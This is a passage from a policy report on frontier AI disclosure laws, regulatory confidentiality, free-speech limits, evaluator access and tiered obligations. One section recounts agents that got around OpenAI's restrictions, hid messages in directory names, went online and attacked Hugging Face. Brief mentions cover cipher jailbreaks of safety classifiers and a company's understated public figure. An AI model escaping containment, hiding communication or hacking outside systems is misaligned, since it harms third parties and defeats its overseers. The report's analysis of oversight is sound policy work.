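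Outside readers can also find flaws the company has missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock and co-authors, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to evade the safeguards using ciphers, and these findings helped strengthen them.

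### Trade secrets

xAI makes this objection in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law. According to Popular AI, the company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Suppose a developer spends years discovering that old engineering manuals greatly improve a model's reasoning. A rival who reads this in a public summary gets the discovery for nothing, and the developer has less reason to look for the next one.

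California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The trade-secret objection is weaker for most safety information, because a test result shows what a model can do, not how the company built it. A company may be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and readers can't tell from a redaction whether the secret is real.

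A company could give a regulator the complete document and publish a version with ranges instead of exact figures. For details that are hard to summarise, such as hours of computing time, Charnock and co-authors suggest sharing them with third parties under non-disclosure agreements or reporting them confidentially to regulators.

### Stolen parameters

The case for secrecy is strongest for details of how a company guards its model's parameters, because nobody can undo a theft. A list of the staff with access would help someone plan one. Even admitting that the company couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service might encourage one to try. Reporting these details to a regulator adds another risk, because thieves could then target the regulator's copy.

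But a company that tells nobody about its defences can hide weak ones and is under little pressure to improve them, although much of the harm from a theft could fall on outsiders. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks their approach to securing unreleased parameters.

Government specialists could read the full details on the company's premises, so that no extra copy leaves the building. Illinois allows companies to set the same condition for their auditors. The public could learn whether an independent team had tested the defences and, once the weaknesses it found had been fixed, what kind they were.

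### Honest self-criticism

Safety staff need to be able to write that a test probably missed a dangerous skill, or that they ran out of time. If such a note might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, they may word it vaguely or leave it out. At worst, the company stops looking for problems it would have to report.

The best approach is to require developers to carry out the assessment as well as report it. SB 53 does this indirectly by holding each large developer to the tests it promised in its framework. A law can also require developers to disclose final results and their reasons for a release without requiring every draft and email behind them.

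Confidential review can also help people be candid. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and publishes the lessons without names. In AI, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions for work on a report about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

The drawback is that the public may learn only that a review took place. Reviewers should at least be free to publish their conclusions and say whether the company removed anything important, as METR did after Anthropic redacted its November report.

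### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the removed text for five years.

Suppose a company reports in March 2027 that its model exceeded a danger threshold, but removes the name of the test "to protect public safety". Readers still learn that the result was worrying. If the attorney general investigates in 2030, the company should still have the unredacted report. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to send the state a copy of it in the meantime, so it's possible that nobody outside the company will check whether the redaction was justified.

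A company can avoid SB 53's redaction rules by leaving a finding out of its published summary. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the company has no duty to tell readers that something is missing. A serious omission might break the ban on misleading statements, but the company could reply that every summary leaves things out.

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from unauthorised access. Journalists can't obtain these summaries, incident reports or whistleblowers' reports through a public-records request. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits. They said that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention trade secrets.

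The Office and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks. SB 53 doesn't extend this permission to the internal-use summaries, and the Office's anonymised annual report covers only incidents. A few officials in an emergency agency may therefore be the only outsiders who read a company's summary of the risks from an unreleased model. Charnock and co-authors note that companies could reuse these summaries, with redactions, in their public reports, which would save them work.

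### The EU's private reports

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. Because the AI Office receives the model report itself, it can see what the company left out of a published summary. Californian officials would have to ask for the original or sue.

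Under California's law, if a large developer releases a new frontier model without a transparency report, anyone who knows that the law covers the model can see the breach and complain. In the EU, a missing summary may be lawful. The EU's approach depends heavily on the AI Office, because few other people have the documents to correct its staff if they misread a report. California's approach works only if the summaries contain enough information for outsiders to judge.

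### Can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits American disclosure laws because it protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and companies have both rights. Courts apply one of three tests, depending on what the law requires a company to say.

| What the company must say | Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial information | *Zauderer* | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
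| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going much further than necessary |
| Non-commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Court held that Ohio could require the lawyer to say so.

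*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the limits of that leniency. In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered AB 587, a state law that required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether and how it defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and how much of each it had acted on. Omitting required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

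A lower court upheld the law under *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested political questions. Calling this transparency did not justify the requirement, the court held, because the relevant question was "transparency into what?" If transparency alone were enough, the judges reasoned, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations because some customers might care.

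The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed it, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways. It did not decide whether the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and explain how they enforce them if the requirement did not refer to those six kinds of content.

### Facts and forecasts

On 9 November 2026, the same court ruled on two Californian climate laws. A divided panel held that the state could probably require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges wrote that these facts, which mattered to investors, "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether the *Zauderer*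 test, which is easier for the state to meet, would apply.

In a preliminary ruling, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The risk reports called for predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and for judgements about how climate change should affect a company's plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The case continues.

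Parts of SB 53 resemble each kind of report. A model's release date, its test scores and the involvement of outside evaluators are facts about the company's own work. But a summary of catastrophic risk may include a forecast of events that have never happened and about which experts disagree. California could reply that SB 53 only requires companies to report assessments they have actually made, using methods they chose themselves. A company could answer that the state still defines the risk and requires an opinion on it. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, the other duties could survive, because SB 53 provides that its valid parts stay in force.

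In the climate case, the court accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected California's separate claim that the laws were needed to prevent misleading advertising, because the state hadn't shown that such advertising was common. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the state will find it harder to show what the reports required by that law achieve.

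### The challenge to AB 2013

In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, finding that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech. He saw no sign that California planned to censor models because of their training data, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard but cautioned that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", LawAI reports.

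On appeal, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the November hearing where the state's power to demand information would end. As of late November, the court had not ruled.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports California. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws can break companies' control over information about their systems and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The climate ruling should also help California, because a summary of training data is mostly a factual account of the company's own work.

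### Would private reports be safer in court?

The AB 587 reports went to the attorney general, but the Ninth Circuit called them public, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a confidential report like SB 53's internal-use summaries.

Confidentiality should in some ways help the state defend a disclosure duty in court. In the AB 587 case, the court considered the backlash companies would face whatever they reported, and a confidential report doesn't expose a company to that. Confidential reporting is also a narrower way than publication to get information to officials, who have long required companies to file tax returns and accident reports.

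But an opinion is still an opinion when it's disclosed confidentially, and confidentiality could weaken one of California's arguments. The court treated emissions figures as commercial speech partly because investors could use them. Investors and customers wouldn't see a confidential summary, so California couldn't defend requiring one as a way to inform the market. It would have to rely on its need to prevent and respond to disasters.

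That is a strong interest, and a confidential report serves it with less burden on the company, so private reports are probably easier to defend legally. A cautious legislature could require companies to publish facts and send their forecasts only to the regulator. The public would then learn that a model had scored 63.7% on a biology test, but not whether the company thought that score was dangerous.

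## Have the extra disclosures been complete and accurate, and who checks them?

Developers of advanced models omit a lot from their disclosures, and outsiders can rarely tell whether what they do disclose is true. Two studies from late 2025 measured how much companies disclose and promise. There is less evidence on accuracy, and it comes mostly from a few cases in 2026 in which an evaluator read a company's private documents or a company's agents broke into someone else's systems.

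### How much do companies publish?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report the third and latest round in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers score each company out of 100, using indicators that each have a definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an example of a good enough disclosure. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its tests and risks; and its use and effects after release.

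The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to submit their own transparency reports but gathered the information itself for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and the team reviewed everything the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more.

The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

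The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but that rise and the sharp fall in 2025 are both partly due to changes in method. In 2024 companies could submit information they had never published, which produced much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers scored several companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set stricter criteria for several indicators. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, however. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its flagship model took 6 × 10^23 operations to train, but gave no such figure in 2025. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least, although the additional duties depend on it.

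Companies are more open about safety tests, but they often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate scores.

The Index can't show whether SB 53 works, because the researchers finished it before the law took effect. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but the code was only a few months old, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Many of the indicators cover matters that the frontier laws don't, such as energy use. A company earns a point on the Index by disclosing information, which may be inaccurate.

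### What do the safety frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also worked out what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion.

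| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The imaginary company would score 54% overall, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. They have the most room to improve in governance. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

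Most companies' frameworks scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether a company's safeguards are strong enough by its own standards.

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The grading also covers only what companies have written down. A company may take precautions its framework doesn't mention, or ignore ones it does. Stelling and colleagues looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement.

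### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

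| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an investigation and fix some weaknesses; testing later resumes |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
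| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and staff connect them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation |

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, and didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it didn't know either. The leaders who handled the July security problem were unaware of the message board that another team had noticed in May. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A duty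 to report incidents is of limited use when a company hasn't connected what its own staff have seen.

Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, SB 53 may not have required it to tell California. The attack caused no known injuries and only limited financial loss, so it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that it met all three conditions for that category:

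- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available without trying to hide it. OpenAI's August account adds that they encoded messages in directory names. That was an unauthorised channel, though it isn't clear that its purpose was to deceive anyone.
- **It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.** This condition is probably met. OpenAI wanted to see whether the models could hack software in a closed environment, and didn't plan an attack on a real company.
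- **The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. The agents displayed alarming skills, but the harm they did was far below a catastrophe as the law defines it.

All three conditions must hold before a company has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether they hold, even though reports are meant to give officials that kind of information. The laws in New York and Illinois will have the same gap.

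A mandatory report could also have been much shorter than what OpenAI published voluntarily, which included a detailed timeline, extracts from the agents' reasoning, and an analysis of what went wrong in training. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say little, which gives the next company a reason to keep quiet.

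### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR has twice found serious problems with Anthropic's published risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

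The August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below two, but a reader of the public sentence could easily have imagined 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

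The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's own estimate of the speed-up is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR settled on about two, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

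Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from following all of METR's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it is.

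A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, describes the disclosure as a quiet correction to the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anything Anthropic published about those safeguards during the eleven months would have been incomplete, even if everyone who wrote it was honest.

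### A complaint about a published framework

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without following its own framework. The dispute was about which safeguards the framework required at the risk rating OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, replied that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

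Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. If a court accepted ambiguity as a defence, companies would have another reason to write vague frameworks; otherwise, they would have to settle what their rules mean before releasing a model. Only the attorney general can bring such a case.

### Four ways to check

**Whistleblowers** can reveal what a company has deliberately hidden, even if the state doesn't know where to look. But they can report only what they have seen and recognised as dangerous. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages in May may not have known that a serious breach was beginning. SB 53's special protection for safety staff may also not cover a researcher who finds a problem during a training run.

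**Penalties for false statements** discourage lying and place little burden on honest companies. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer, or statements that are misleading but literally true. A lawyer could defend "not yet by a factor of 2" by citing the figure of 1.97. The attorney general also has to suspect a problem, which is difficult without access to the private documents.

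**Periodic audits** suit questions that an auditor can settle from records. For example, an auditor could investigate the complaint about OpenAI's framework by checking which safeguards were in place on the release date. Illinois will require periodic audits from 2028. Yearly audits are too slow for some problems, though. In the Hugging Face case, less than ten weeks passed between the agents' first note and the alert that exposed them.

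**Embedded evaluators** can watch while a company is still training a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier. OpenAI's investigation supports this, finding that agents had tried more and more often to probe forbidden parts of their environment during a training run that contributed to the model. But OpenAI found the pattern with a monitor it had improved after the breach, using what it knew by then, so an embedded evaluator might also have missed it.

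An outside organisation can do more than one of these jobs. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports from outside the company, investigated OpenAI's incident, and now has staff inside Anthropic.

### METR at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this access. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

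The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI. Its sources include Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's account of Anthropic's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
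| Staff and time | Six people, with continuing access | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
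| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about internal-only models | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

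Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has retreated to a weaker promise. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

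The most troubling of Transluce's terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't publish the finding. Transluce can still report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

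Anthropic's terms are better for the public, but METR's published work doesn't yet show how well they operate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's two November reports, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The terms were weaker still for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it made no redactions. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check it against the company's records.

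Under the October terms, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This could be an important check, because a company that makes a doubtful redaction risks public criticism from people who have read the original.

### Independence, money and staff

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its examiners away, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

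METR's record partly eases the worry that evaluators are too friendly with developers. It has published criticisms of two Anthropic reports, calling the evidence in one inadequate and finding that the other understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But evaluators still depend on developers for access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften its findings, and readers would have no way of knowing.

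Financial ties create a similar pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Refusing fees removes an obvious conflict of interest but leaves evaluators dependent on other funders. If many more companies need evaluators, fees will be hard to avoid. Illinois will let companies choose and pay their auditors, while California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators.

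Qualified assessors are also scarce. METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If five companies each needed that much work on each of four kinds of risk, twice a year, the total would be about 1,100 person-weeks, or 24 people working 46 weeks a year. That is a small number for an accounting firm, but twice the combined size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI. Yearly audits would require additional work.

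The same few organisations already do much of the checking. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Using one evaluator makes it easier to compare companies, but any blind spot in its methods would affect all four. Anthropic has also brought in the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which widens the pool of organisations involved.

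Companies and governments recruit from that pool too. Klyman, who worked on the Transparency Index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised its scores. Michael Chen, who helped write the 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. The office will need people who can tell when a company's confidential report is wrong.

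## How could a tiered scheme be designed?

After choosing a test for the higher tier, legislators still have to decide how steeply duties rise, when each one falls due, and how a company leaves the tier. They can draw on experience with two older laws that use sharp thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) adds duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, made public companies report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Regulators let companies postpone compliance if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

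### How many tiers?

The Digital Services Act has four layers of duties. Every internet intermediary has a few. A company that hosts content must also tell users why it removed something they posted, and an online platform must handle their complaints. On top of these duties, a very large platform must assess its risks to society every year, pay for an independent audit, and give vetted researchers access to data.

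The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has three tiers. The July text defines them as follows.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report at release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
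| Very large frontier developer | The same test, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |

The compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, while the licensed organisation assesses whether the framework is good enough. Few organisations can do the second, harder assessment, which is a good reason to limit that assessment to the largest companies.

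Each extra tier also adds a threshold that companies can plan around and lawyers can dispute. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so some tiers in a five-tier scheme would contain only one or two companies. Two tiers above the baseline are probably enough, and the second is worth having only if its duties would be too burdensome for the companies below it.

### A sudden or gradual increase?

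Peter Iliev's 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance* used the $75 million line as a natural experiment. Companies just above it had to comply from late 2004, and very similar companies just below it didn't. Since companies might have shrunk on purpose to avoid compliance, Iliev used their floats from 2002, before regulators had settled the rule. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the line. It also made their reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had wanted, but on balance it lowered the market value of small companies.

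Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, asked whether companies stayed small to avoid the rule. They compared companies that had reason to stay under $75 million with a control group while regulators kept extending the postponement. Some of the first group invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

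AI developers near a threshold will probably behave similarly, since they too can adjust what the law measures. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations or ask a partner to pay for some of its research. The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer that has spent $990 million could stay out of the large tier by postponing safety tests. Excluding those costs from the total would remove this incentive.

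Iliev's result on market value is less relevant. A share price reflects what a rule does for investors, whereas frontier disclosure is mainly meant to protect people who own no shares in the company. A disclosure law could be worth having even if an AI developer lost value after it passed. Either study would also be hard to repeat for AI, because both needed many companies near the threshold.

Legislators can increase duties more gradually by varying how often a company reports and how closely others check its work. A developer spending $100 million a year on research might send one internal-use summary a year, and one spending $1 billion might send four. Other duties, such as reporting a stolen model or running a biology test, are harder to scale because they can't usefully be done in part. Those duties should start at a threshold low enough to include every company whose failure to disclose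 would be dangerous.

### What should trigger a disclosure?

A disclosure can fall due on a fixed date, at a release, or after an event. Fixed dates are easy to plan for, and they are easy to enforce because a missing report is obvious. But a company may have nothing new to report on the due date, or may learn something urgent soon after it. A release trigger gives customers the information when they need it, but misses models used only inside the company. An event trigger is the fastest of the three if staff recognise the event. OpenAI's staff did not do so in May 2026.

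The Digital Services Act combines fixed dates with triggering events. A very large platform must assess its risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. An AI law could require disclosure when a developer first uses a new model to build other models, with a quarterly deadline as a backstop. That first use is narrow enough to identify and comes months before a release.

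Some releases aren't public. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that supplied a model under security-related confidentiality could delay publishing its report until the first ordinary release, but the Commerce Department would get the report immediately.

### How long should a company have to comply?

| Law or bill | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Four months after the Commission tells a platform that it is in the top tier |
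| SB 53 | None specified; the revenue test uses the previous calendar year |
| Illinois | 90 days before the audit duty applies to a new large developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 90 days for a new large developer's framework, once the law's first year has passed |

How long a company should have to comply after entering a tier depends on the duty. A company can report an incident on its first day, since all it needs is a contact address. A framework takes longer because managers have to agree on thresholds and then test whether staff can apply them. An auditor needs some months of records to examine.

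The FRONTIER Act would check each company's status on the first day of every month. Suppose the bill has been law for several years, and a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and a frontier model starts spending $400 million a year on development in January 2028. Its 36-month spending total reaches $1 billion at the end of June 2030, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 July and its framework is due by 29 September. With revenue of $60 million, the laboratory would not reach the top tier under California's revenue test.

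Someone also has to declare that a company has crossed the threshold. Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months, and the online fashion shop Zalando disputed the figure that put it in the top tier. The Commission had counted all 83 million users, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, because the rest had bought from Zalando itself and not from other sellers on its site. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen the other sellers' material. An AI law based on research spending needs a similar rule, under which all of a company's research and engineering spending should count if it can't separate frontier research from other engineering.

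### How does a company leave?

A company close to a threshold could enter and leave a tier every year. American securities rules avoid this by setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold. Under amendments from 2020, a company whose public float has crossed $75 million stays in the category until its float falls below $60 million. The Digital Services Act instead ends a platform's special status after a full year below 45 million users. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would have a similar effect, because a burst of spending would keep a company in its tier for up to three years.

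Some duties should continue after a developer leaves the tier that imposed them. A developer that lays off most of its researchers may still have its most dangerous model on sale, and may have fewer people watching it. Duties tied to a particular model, such as reporting incidents and protecting the model's parameters, should therefore last until the developer has withdrawn the model and securely stored or deleted it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company would have to keep each full audit report for as long as it has a frontier model on the market and for five years afterward.

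### One report for several governments

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which makes a shared document plausible. Securities law offers a precedent. Since 1991, the United States has let large Canadian companies use their Canadian disclosure documents to sell shares to Americans.

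The EU's model report already contains most of what a Californian summary needs. But signatories to the EU code must always consider harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention, and the AI Office keeps confidential much of what California requires companies to publish. A single report with a common core and a short annex for each government would deal with both differences. The core would describe the model, the tests and the results. The EU's annex would cover manipulation, and California's would state which parts of the report are public.

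Incident reports are easier to share because every government wants roughly the same information. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports companies send to the federal government. A company would then write only one report, and each state could still act on it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that many governments will want to hear about serious harm within their own borders, so the same arrangement could extend to other countries.

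If governments accept reports filed with one another, companies may file with whichever government requires the least. A government should accept a report filed elsewhere only if the other government requires at least as much disclosure, and it should keep the right to ask the company its own questions. Otherwise a badly written report would mislead several regulators at once.

### What would it cost?

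The best-known official cost estimates for an AI law concern a different part of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. They come from a 2021 study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies for the European Commission. From this study, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking. A company with no quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to run it.

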